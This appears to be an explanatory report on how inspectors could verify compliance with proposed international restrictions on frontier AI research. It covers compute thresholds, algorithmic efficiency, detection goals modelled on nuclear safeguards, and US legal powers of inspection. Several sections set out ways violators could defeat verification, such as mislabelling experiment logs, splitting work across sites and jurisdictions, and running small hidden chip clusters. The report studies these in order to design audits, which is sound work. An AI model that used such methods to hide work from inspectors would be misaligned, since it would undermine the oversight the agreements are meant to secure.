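# Auditing compliance with AI research restrictions when the work is split up or hidden

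## What AI research restrictions are and why they are hard to check

An AI research restriction is a rule that limits which questions researchers may work on, or the conditions under which they may work on them. More familiar AI rules govern what a product may do or how much computing may go into training a model. As of December 2026, no international agreement restricts AI research, but researchers have drafted a detailed one. Any government that signed it would want to know whether the others were complying.

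In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) judges that AI research is probably harder to detect than secret weapons programmes. The only inputs to AI research with much of a physical presence are chips and data centres, and it needs fairly few of them.

### Compute, algorithms and data

The main inputs to AI progress are compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run a model. Engineers measure the size of a job in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Data is the text, images, code and worked problems from which a model learns. Algorithms include the design of the model, the procedure that adjusts it during training, and the techniques for getting better answers from it afterwards. A developer short of one input can often make up for it with another. For example, a better algorithm can produce an equally capable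 model with fewer operations.

That substitution is the main argument for limiting research as well as large training runs. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. They think that ASI built with anything like present methods could cause human extinction. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about four times the ceiling.

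A fixed ceiling weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The two thresholds are a factor of 100 apart, so at that rate a model that needs a banned run of just over 10^24 FLOP today would need a run too small to require approval after about 4.2 years. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster that the draft would allow outside monitored facilities, could finish such a run in about a week.

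Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the model design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that might come with little warning. Some approach other than deep learning might also need far less compute from the start, so limits on chips would barely restrict it.

Some researchers who work on verification would not go this far. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper written largely at the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cover only rules on large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for months. Checking anything smaller would mean intruding on modest clusters and even consumer hardware, and they see some merit in limiting what governments may look at. They accept that, under this approach, no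 rule can hold back a given capability indefinitely. Verification would allow oversight of the newest systems while the world prepared its defences.

Much of this disagreement is about how long a halt has to last. A threefold yearly drift has a limited effect on a pause of a year or two. Scher and colleagues have decades in mind, and over that time the drift makes any limit on compute alone ineffective. They concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea.

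### What the draft agreement would restrict

Article VIII of their draft lists four kinds of restricted research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, where these would bring large gains towards superintelligence or sharply reduce the compute it requires;
- ways of spreading training over scattered computers so that ASI development could escape monitored facilities, and training methods designed to evade the FLOP thresholds;
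- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Some of these are on the list mainly because they would undermine compliance checks. An inspectorate (the national or international body that carries out audits and inspections) cannot monitor a training run spread across sites it does not know about, or count chips from a factory that nobody tracks. More efficient chips make a data centre easier to hide because it draws less power for the same work. Training data is not listed separately, although Scher argues that a durable halt would have to address data too.

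The draft then divides restricted research into two classes. Controlled research may continue under monitoring, with the work open to review by a Research Controls division inside the agreement's technical body. Prohibited research may not happen at all. Article VIII leaves the division to decide which projects belong in each class, and the division can move the boundary later, so any examples are guesses about how it would rule. A successor to the transformer that matched the best current models with a tenth of the compute would be an obvious candidate for prohibition. A small study of how an existing general-purpose training method behaves might well be controlled, because it is probably harmless but close enough to the boundary that a reviewer would want to see the plans and code. A system that diagnoses disease from medical scans is permitted, since the draft encourages work on specific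 applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, provided it does not advance general abilities.

This wording is harder to audit than a FLOP threshold. An auditor can in principle count operations, but deciding whether a piece of work "would materially advance toward ASI" means judging its consequences, and Scher admits that predicting the downstream effects of research is inherently difficult. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe can check any rule that can be stated as a measurable property of models, data or code, but Article VIII is not yet such a rule. The draft does suggest one way to make it one. In training runs between the two thresholds, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods, perhaps from a published list. A new method in such a run would be evidence that someone somewhere had done restricted research.

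Article VIII also covers people who support prohibited research without doing it themselves. States that join may not assist such research, and the draft's list of what counts as assistance includes funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing and supplying chips. The accompanying commentary explains why the list is so long with the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. Each of the three states is responsible for its own part and cannot use the defense that the real research took place elsewhere.

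### The political position in December 2026

When Scher and colleagues published the draft, they wrote that the political will for it did not exist. Since then, support for slowing AI down has grown inside AI companies. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

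On 28 July employees of several competing companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

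The signatories are individuals, but some of them run the companies concerned. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters his company had helped shape the wording. The statement asks for the means to slow down later. It does not ask for a pause now or name any line of research that should stop. Nolan found experts who thought the means to slow down had to include a neutral way to verify that a slowdown was really happening.

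Governments have moved more slowly. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to a Chinese foreign ministry statement of 19 May in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, both sides announced a standing dialogue on risks and benefits, with a meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI as a whole, so the phrase has a different meaning here than in the draft agreement. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,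 noted that it was unclear which incidents would call for using the channel.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. The same day, Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. On 20 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these commitments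 limits research or lets either country inspect the other's laboratories.

### Three problems for an auditor

Scher uses "verification" to mean anything that gives one party better grounds for believing that another is keeping the rules, including spying and satellite photographs as well as cooperation. An administrative audit is narrower. Officials with regulatory powers examine records, interview staff and visit premises, and they don't need to suspect a crime first. An inspection is the visit itself. It may be a routine part of an audit, or it may be a challenge inspection, made at short notice because another party to the agreement suspects a particular place. One proposal, whole-lab inspection, would give foreign inspectors physical access to an AI company and read-only access to its internal records.

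A company could develop a prohibited training method in its own laboratory, a declared site (one that its owner has reported to the inspectorate), and log the experiments as maintenance on an approved model. Inspectors would know where the laboratory is, but they would have to find out whether the log is true.

The company could instead divide the work among several sites, making it a split project. For example, a university group in one country could do the mathematics, a contractor in another could run small trials, and a subsidiary in a third could test the result on rented chips. All three may be declared sites with honest records, and the work at each may look permitted when an auditor sees it alone. Or the company could put the whole team in a building it has never reported. Auditors would not know the building exists, so they would have no records to examine.

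Baker and colleagues offer a useful way of sorting these cases. They reduce verification to four claims that an inspectorate has to confirm:

| Subgoal | What the inspectorate must confirm | How a violator might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared computing took place as described | Log a prohibited experiment as something else |
| 1.B | Declared computing, truthfully described, obeys the rules | Report the work openly and hope that nobody sees what it is |
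| 2.A | Declared data centres run no large undeclared jobs | Leave the experiment out of the log |
| 2.B | No large undeclared clusters of chips exist | Build or rent a hidden one |

If all four claims hold, nobody has used large-scale compute in breach of the rules. But a violator needs to falsify only one claim and will choose the easiest, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the lowest of the four detection probabilities, P = min(p₁A, p₁B, p₂A, p₂B). An inspectorate that would catch nine in ten false logs but only two in ten hidden clusters has about a 20 per cent chance of catching a careful violator, and spending more on reading logs closely would not raise that chance.

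Prohibited work at a declared site falls under 1.A, 1.B or 2.A, and an undeclared site under 2.B. A split project does not fit this scheme well. Baker and colleagues note that small violations in different categories can add up to a large one, and they suggest setting a stricter threshold for each subgoal to leave a margin. That helps when the inspectorate already knows whose violations to add together. They also treat scattered chips as one cluster, but only if a single entity controls them, and a split project hides that common control. The problem is worse for research, because the parts of a research project need not share any computing, and the university group can pass its result to the contractor in a two-page note.

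*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws a similar line. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers a hypothetical US-Chinese agreement to declare large training runs. He calls a clandestine cluster a detection problem, and a run distributed over several firms or jurisdictions a problem of accounting and attribution. To detect a hidden cluster, inspectors have to search for it using power records, satellite images and informants. To attribute a distributed run, they have to show that facts they may already hold in separate files belong to one project, and establish who directed it. Daley treats algorithmic efficiency as separate from both problems. When methods improve, a fully compliant run can produce the kind of model that the threshold was meant to prevent, which leaves no violation to detect or attribute. Restrictions on research aim to close that gap, but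 they require auditors to look for something much smaller than a training run.

### Who might break the rules

Scher considers three kinds of violator. The first is a state running a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence, with excellent security and perhaps its own hidden data centres. The inspectorate may not know the project exists. The second is an established organisation such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which is highly capable, well known to the authorities and mostly law-abiding. The third is a rogue academic or small group, possibly acting out of conviction, who would probably make slow progress unless they found a new paradigm.

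Audits are most useful against established organisations, which have premises, payrolls, lawyers and a great deal to lose. Rogue academics have little infrastructure to find, but some may reveal themselves by publishing. States are the hardest to audit because they can also corrupt the audit, for instance by warning a site before inspectors arrive. Criminalising the research would itself reduce how much of it is done. Scher guesses that if countries did so, total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he labels the figure speculative.

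His paper catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking compliance and groups them by target:

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblower channels, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | AI review of code, full-time auditors on site, registration of research plans in advance |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for novel methods, monitoring of what models are asked to do |
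| Non-proliferation | 3 | Keeping algorithms, data and research-capable models from spreading |

Five of the 28 mechanisms, including all those under non-proliferation, give other countries some added confidence by making violations less likely, but they are not verification in the ordinary sense. Scher ranks the mechanisms within each group by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks, so the order is based on one specialist's judgement, not on field trials.

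No group of mechanisms in the catalogue specifically targets split projects, although several mechanisms would help against them. The clearest example is reviewing training runs for novel methods. A team might develop a new algorithm on a small hidden cluster and then need a large monitored one to exploit it, in which case the review could expose the connection between the two. The review would find nothing if the team did all its work on the hidden cluster.

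Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and he expects it to get harder as AI systems take over more of the research. At present, a covert project generally needs skilled people as well as chips. Plausibly only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills, and any of them might talk to an inspector. Once AI models can do the research, a covert project will need only the chips.

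## How small a violation the audit must be able to catch

No inspectorate can find every breach of a research restriction. Someone who works out a better training method on paper and tells nobody may already have broken the rules, and no audit will detect it. So before an inspectorate hires staff or visits sites, it needs a more modest goal that it could meet. The goal should specify the smallest violation that matters, the probability of catching it, and the time allowed for doing so. The time limit matters because even a 90 per cent chance of detection is of little use if inspectors find the violation two years after the work is finished.

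### The goal that nuclear inspectors use

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material from civilian reactors and laboratories to build weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets the smallest violation that inspectors should be able to detect at one "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for the usual manufacturing losses. The time allowed for detection depends on how long the violator would need to turn that material into bomb parts. The detection goals below come from the 2001 edition, which the 2022 edition has replaced.

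| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

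Inspectors usually set the probability at 20, 50 or 90 per cent. This is the chance of picking at least one defective item to check. The chance of detecting the defect can be lower, because an instrument may miss it.

A committee chose the IAEA's figures, although they look like physical constants. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts that the agency's formal objective was "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities", with neither term defined. An advisory group supplied figures in 1977 and called them provisional guidelines. Cochran thinks they are too lax. He would cut the quantities of plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, and he points out that a one-month detection goal is longer than the 7 to 10 days a violator would need. He finds that estimate reasonable because, by his reckoning,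 Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also thinks a month is far too short for diplomacy to stop a government that has already started. The figures of 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium were still in the agency's glossary 17 years after his paper.

A goal also covers only the places where inspectors apply it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the agency's earlier system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection. The stronger system that followed has had no known major failure.

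Nuclear inspectors can define the smallest violation they must detect in kilograms because a bomb needs a minimum amount of material, and making that material is the hardest step. AI research has no such minimum. The closest equivalent is the amount of computing needed to test an idea.

### How much computing a discovery takes

The best evidence comes from Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the draft agreement. He listed 36 innovations that developers had used to pre-train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and their predecessors. Pre-training is the first and usually longest phase of training. For each innovation, he added up the FLOP used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison, and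 calculated the combined speed of the chips.

Scher then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under a cap. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half. A separate limit of 10^21 total FLOP, his rounded figure for training the 2019 model GPT-2, would also have ruled out only about half.

Each cap allows some innovations that the other would block. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's memory among many chips, took a negligible number of operations to develop but needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s. LLM.int8(), which runs models at lower numerical precision, took 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP on hardware slower than two H100s. Barnett has hardware figures for 23 of the innovations, and only about ten of those fit under both caps.

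One of the ten is the transformer. Its inventors used eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Their published experiments used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. To catch a similar innovation at the experimental stage, an inspectorate would have to detect work that one modern chip could do in little more than a day.

Barnett's totals could be too low or too high. They leave out failed experiments and early exploration, so the teams used more compute than he counts. But these teams mostly had plenty of compute and little reason to save it, so a team in hiding might need less. He covers only pre-training innovations that reached open models, so reinforcement learning and other later stages are missing.

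The "half" also depends on older work. Among innovations that took a measurable amount of computing, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. All eight innovations from 2024 in his table took more than 10^21 FLOP. If the trends continued to 2028, the typical new innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, so its development would be much easier to detect. But the trend reflects how much computing researchers chose to use as their budgets grew, so it is weak evidence of how much they would need under a ban.

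### Whether research can do without large computers

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give some reason to doubt Barnett's conclusion that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. They trained models of at most 29 million parameters and measured how many more operations an LSTM (the main language-model design before the transformer) needs to match a transformer. The gap widened with scale, from about 8 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a stricter one. At 2023 training budgets, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the switch to transformers is projected to save a factor of 352 in compute.

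A second change was the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, under which developers put less of a training budget into model size and more into data. It raised efficiency by a further factor of 3.7 at that scale. Because efficiency gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them by their logarithms, and on that measure the two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress they could reconstruct. Most of the other improvements they tested each raised efficiency by less than a factor of two at any scale.

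They conclude that if the big gains appear only in big runs, a team confined to small computers may not recognise a major discovery it has made. According to Scher, engineers in industry similarly report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones. To find out whether its idea works at larger scale, a team would have to use more chips, which makes the team easier to detect.

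This is only partly reassuring, because the two big changes behaved differently in small experiments. The transformer was already clearly better than the LSTM in tiny models, so a hidden team would have noticed the improvement. The Chinchilla rule gave similar results to the earlier rule at the scales where researchers had tested the earlier one, and the two diverged only in larger runs. The experiments behind the Chinchilla rule took about 10^23 FLOP by Barnett's count, more than 2,000 times as much as the transformer's. A small secret laboratory would therefore probably miss an advance like Chinchilla, though it might well find one like the transformer.

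Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate trends from very small models by a factor of many thousands, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Their analysis also stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of progress. However, they estimate that efficiency improves by a factor of 2.1 a year, not three. If they are right, the factor of 100 between the draft agreement's two thresholds would last 6.2 years instead of 4.2, longer than its drafters fear. It might last longer still, because the 2.1 comes from a period when training budgets were growing fourfold each year, and a cap would end that growth.

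*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues the opposite, using DeepSeek-V3 as its example. Training that model took 2.8 million chip-hours, while a Llama model that performed no better took 30.8 million on better chips. The paper infers that algorithms would keep improving even if compute stopped growing. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but even if they are accurate, 2.8 million chip-hours is about 20 years of work for sixteen chips. The example suggests that progress can continue without more compute, but it is little evidence about whether progress can continue on the amount a team could hide, which is what matters for an audit.

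Scher thinks that nobody has publicly established how much a lack of compute slows research, and that studies of automated research disagree about it. An inspectorate would therefore have to set its detection goal without knowing the answer.

### What a limit on chips would catch

The sixteen H100s that the draft agreement allows outside monitored facilities cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues wanted a limit high enough to leave ordinary computer owners alone and low enough that a banned training run on unmonitored chips would take impossibly long. Whether it does the second job is a matter of arithmetic:

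time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second at 16-bit precision. Real jobs achieve only a share of that speed, called utilisation, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The table assumes 40 per cent utilisation, so sixteen chips take longer to reach 10^22 FLOP than the week they would need at full speed.

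| Amount of computing | FLOP | Eight H100s | Sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published experiments behind the transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 3.5 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Enough for half of Barnett's innovations | 10^21 | 3.7 days | 1.8 days |
| Draft's monitoring threshold | 10^22 | 37 days | 18 days |
| Draft's ban on further training of existing models | 10^23 | 1 year | 6 months |
| Draft's ban on training new models | 10^24 | 10 years | 5 years |

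The limit works well against training a new model above the ban threshold. That would take five years, which is a long time to keep a secret, and the model would be out of date before it was ready. The limit works less well against further training of an existing model, which the draft bans above a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. A patient team could pass that threshold in six months.

The limit does very little to restrict research. In a year, sixteen H100s could perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, enough for 200 projects of 10^21 FLOP each. If total operations were the only constraint, they could have repeated the published experiments for any one of 35 of Barnett's 36 innovations within a year. In practice, the main exceptions would be methods for spreading training over many chips, because some of these methods need hundreds of chips at once, if only briefly. Such methods are among the draft's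 main targets.

An inspectorate could try setting the limit lower, but it would then have to find the smaller clusters. Scher calls eight H100s "effectively undetectable", because he knows of no mechanism that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. (Several small clusters working together are a harder problem again.)

By the same arithmetic, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach the ban threshold in 29 days, so annual inspections to find such clusters would usually come too late. Daley points out that finding a prohibited run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

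No realistic schedule of visits is frequent enough to reliably catch small experiments while they are running. An inspector who arrived at a random moment once a quarter would have about a 4 per cent chance of finding a 3.7-day job in progress. But the IAEA calculates such chances from how long the evidence lasts, which can be much longer than the event. An experiment leaves behind code, logs, notes and people who remember it, and an audit of research below the chip limit has to look for these.

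An inspectorate probably needs two goals. It might aim for a 90 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s within a month, and accept a 20 per cent chance of finding a 10^21 FLOP research project within a year. Even a 20 per cent chance may deter an established company, especially one that would have to run many such projects to make progress.

### Counting researchers instead of chips

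If small experiments are nearly invisible, the people who run them may be easier to watch, but how much easier depends on how many there are. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate thousands if only technical staff at the leading AI companies are counted, and tens of millions if every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company is counted as well. They settle on tens of thousands.

An inspectorate could interview tens of thousands of people. At 100 interviews each working day, it would get through 20,000 in 200 working days. It could not hope to interview tens of millions, so it would have to choose whom to talk to.

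A larger secret team is also more likely to have a leak. Suppose each member has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* members reports it is then 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is 92 per cent for a team of 50 and 23 per cent for a team of five. The 5 per cent is invented and real colleagues influence one another, but the effect of team size would hold for any similar figure.

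This is why AI systems that do research are a problem for audits. If they let five people do the work of 50, the chance of a leak falls by three quarters, and the five may not need to be especially skilled. AI systems are also trivial to copy, and smaller ones run on consumer hardware. The draft's training thresholds would not count this work, because proposing methods and writing code for experiments involves running a model rather than training one. Scher and colleagues accept that once such models exist, controls would also have to cover how people use them, which would be more invasive. They would rather stop before anyone trains such a model.

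It may be too late for that. In June 2026, Scher reported that the leading companies were working to automate their own engineers' and researchers' work, but that people were still important to it. He expected that balance to shift substantially within several years. He thought AI systems would probably be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. The company employees who signed the July statement gave a similar warning. None of this shows how small a competent secret team could be today, which is the figure an inspectorate would most want. A goal that relies on interviews and whistleblowers should therefore have an early review date.

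Automation does give inspectors one advantage, because reading everything an AI system writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading everything a person writes. But this advantage only applies to AI systems running on chips that the inspectorate can already monitor.

### Three inspections or seven

Calculating what sixteen chips could do in a year does not settle whether a 20 per cent chance of catching them is good enough. Governments faced a similar choice in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would need to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

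Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and Daley stresses that neither came from a seismologist. Each extra visit also gave the other side another opportunity to spy. The two governments disagreed about procedures and wording too, and never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

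The science did limit what either side could plausibly claim. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed that this would be easy and said that any chance of cheating was too much. Supporters pointed to how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the other signs.

Daley expects the same argument over compute thresholds, where people will dispute how large a hidden run inspectors must be able to find, and how reliably and how soon they must find it. An opponent could point out that sixteen chips might complete 200 projects in a year, and a supporter could reply that the same chips would need five years to train a banned model.

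## Legal powers to enter sites, demand records and question staff

Inspectors have no automatic right to see the code and notes a small experiment leaves behind, or to question the people who remember it. A law has to establish who must file declarations, which records officials can demand, when they may enter a building and whom they may question. It should also let them follow the work to affiliates, contractors and cloud providers, because the most revealing document in a split project may be in another company's files. American regulators already have powers like these over other industries. The AI laws now in force, however, mostly regulate products and contain little about research. Inspectors have no powers on another state's territory unless that state has agreed to them.

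### Entering a laboratory under American law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. Police looking for evidence of a crime normally need a warrant based on probable cause. Officials checking compliance with a regulation can get an administrative warrant more easily. In *Camara* (1967), a case about housing inspections, the Supreme Court held that an inspector needs a warrant if the occupant refuses entry, but that a judge may grant one because the building falls within a reasonable inspection plan, even without specific suspicion of that building. *Barlow's* (1978) applied the same approach to workplace safety inspections. An AI inspectorate could probably rely on a similar neutral plan, such as a yearly visit to every company with more than sixteen H100s.

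Records are easier to get than entry to a site. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015), motel owners challenged a city ordinance that let police read guest registers on demand. An owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The justices struck the ordinance down by five votes to four because owners had no chance to put their objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. Officials can easily meet this requirement by issuing an administrative subpoena, typically a simple form, which doesn't require probable cause. The business can then comply or ask a judge to cancel it. In 2002, the Justice Department counted about 335 federal powers to issue such subpoenas.

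Surprise visits remain possible, because a judge can approve a warrant without telling the business. Officers who reasonably suspect that someone will alter the records can guard them until a hearing. That works for a motel register, but a laboratory's experiment logs may be on servers in another state, and staff may be able to edit them from home. Guarding them could mean locking the whole company out of its own systems, which a judge might well hesitate to allow.

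Some businesses get less protection. In industries with a long history of close government oversight, inspectors may enter without a warrant. The U.S. Supreme Court counted only four in *Patel*: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Even there, an inspection scheme has to meet three conditions from an earlier case, *Burger* (1987):

- the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry;
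- inspections without a warrant are necessary to the scheme;
- the rules make inspections regular and predictable enough to stand in for a warrant.

An AI laboratory would have trouble qualifying for the exception today. Most of the rules that bind it apply to businesses in general, and the justices held that such rules do not count. SCOTUSblog read the decision as confining the exception to "intrinsically dangerous" industries. Hotels fell outside it because people can misuse almost any premises without the business itself being dangerous. A company that trains models to read medical scans could make the same argument. A laboratory licensed to do controlled research would find that argument harder to make, since the danger would be the reason for the licence.

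Congress could strengthen the case for warrantless inspections with detailed licensing rules and a fixed schedule of visits, like the one in the mining scheme the Court upheld, which required at least four inspections a year. But an inspection law probably cannot make an industry closely regulated by itself. The majority in *Patel* said Los Angeles was wise not to argue that its own ordinance had done so.

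Lower courts have been more willing to treat industries as closely regulated. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, has added salmon fishing, commercial fishing and family day care to the list, according to its *Killgore* opinion on FindLaw. The Tenth Circuit (2024) considered a Kansas law that gives kennel owners 30 minutes to open their premises after an inspector arrives, and sent the case back to a lower court to determine whether the owner's business was closely regulated.

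Because the law is unsettled, an inspectorate should plan on getting warrants. The exception for closely regulated industries would be least useful against a split project, because a university mathematics group or a small software contractor would not become part of such an industry by doing one piece of the work.

Administrative powers also can't be used mainly for ordinary crime control, a limit that matters for research bans. In May 2025 a federal court in Texas refused to issue an administrative warrant for a workplace immigration raid because the government was trying to meet a lower standard than a criminal search requires, according to Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use*. If breaking a research restriction were a crime, inspectors who found signs of a deliberate breach would at some point have to hand the case to police, who would need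 probable cause.

Criminal penalties also make interviews harder, because the Fifth Amendment lets researchers refuse to answer questions if the truth might incriminate them. A company cannot withhold its records on that ground. Prosecutors could offer junior staff immunity in return for answers, which may be more useful than a conviction when the aim is to find the other parts of a split project.

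### Constitutional challenges to the restriction

Auditing compliance with a rule is of little use if a court strikes the rule down. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine two policies: licensing the release of AI models, and classifying AI research so that publishing it becomes illegal. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, because people write them for other people to read, but probably doesn't protect the model's weights, the huge set of numbers that training produces. Their main precedent is a 1990s case in which a researcher, Bernstein, challenged the licence he needed to publish an encryption program. A district court agreed that his software was speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains open.

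Classifying research would be a classic prior restraint, meaning that the government bans material before it is published. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. To defend one, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher expect the result to depend on whether a court believes that misaligned AI poses such a threat. Research at companies may get less protection than research at universities.

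Article VIII of the draft agreement forbids teaching and publishing prohibited research, so it would face this problem in the United States. A ban on running certain experiments should be easier to defend, since it regulates what people do with chips. The difference matters for split projects. Suppose a university group sends a contractor a two-page note describing a new training method. An auditor could probably subpoena the note as evidence, but a court might decide that the group had a right to send it.

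Mark and Scher also conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts are reluctant to find powers this large in old statutes. Even then, the usual procedure for making regulations may be too slow for AI. That would be a problem for the draft agreement, which lets an international body move the line between controlled and prohibited research as conditions change. On its page for Mark (2025), *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supervised the project, calls the analysis a starting point and not the final word.

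### What AI laws allow auditors to see

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It does not provide for inspections or outside audits. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by an advocate of licensed private auditors, says that New York and Illinois also have transparency laws and argues that outsiders rely almost entirely on what developers choose to tell them.

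A bipartisan federal bill from July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go further. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the level at which the draft agreement would ban training. The bill sorts them by size:

| Developer's size over the past three years | Outside check |
|---|---|
| Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A yearly audit of whether the company follows its own safety framework |
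| Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | The yearly audit, plus a government-licensed verifier that judges whether the framework is good enough and reports at least every six months |

A developer would have to give auditors access to all records, systems and staff reasonably necessary for the audit, although it could forbid note-taking and require auditors to read documents on its premises. The licensed verifier would have to disclose any material limit on its access.

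But these are private auditors whom the developer chooses and pays, and their task is to assess how it manages catastrophic risk. Nobody would be looking for a forbidden training method. Developers would have to register their American offices, but not their data centres or foreign laboratories. The bill is also unclear about how much of the yearly audit officials would see. One clause sends the Commerce Department a redacted copy, while a general clause on redactions requires an unredacted one.

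The bill would give the commerce secretary an emergency power to suspend development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This is the closest the bill comes to restricting research. It would also stop states from imposing their own new audit duties in this area. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending in a House committee, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

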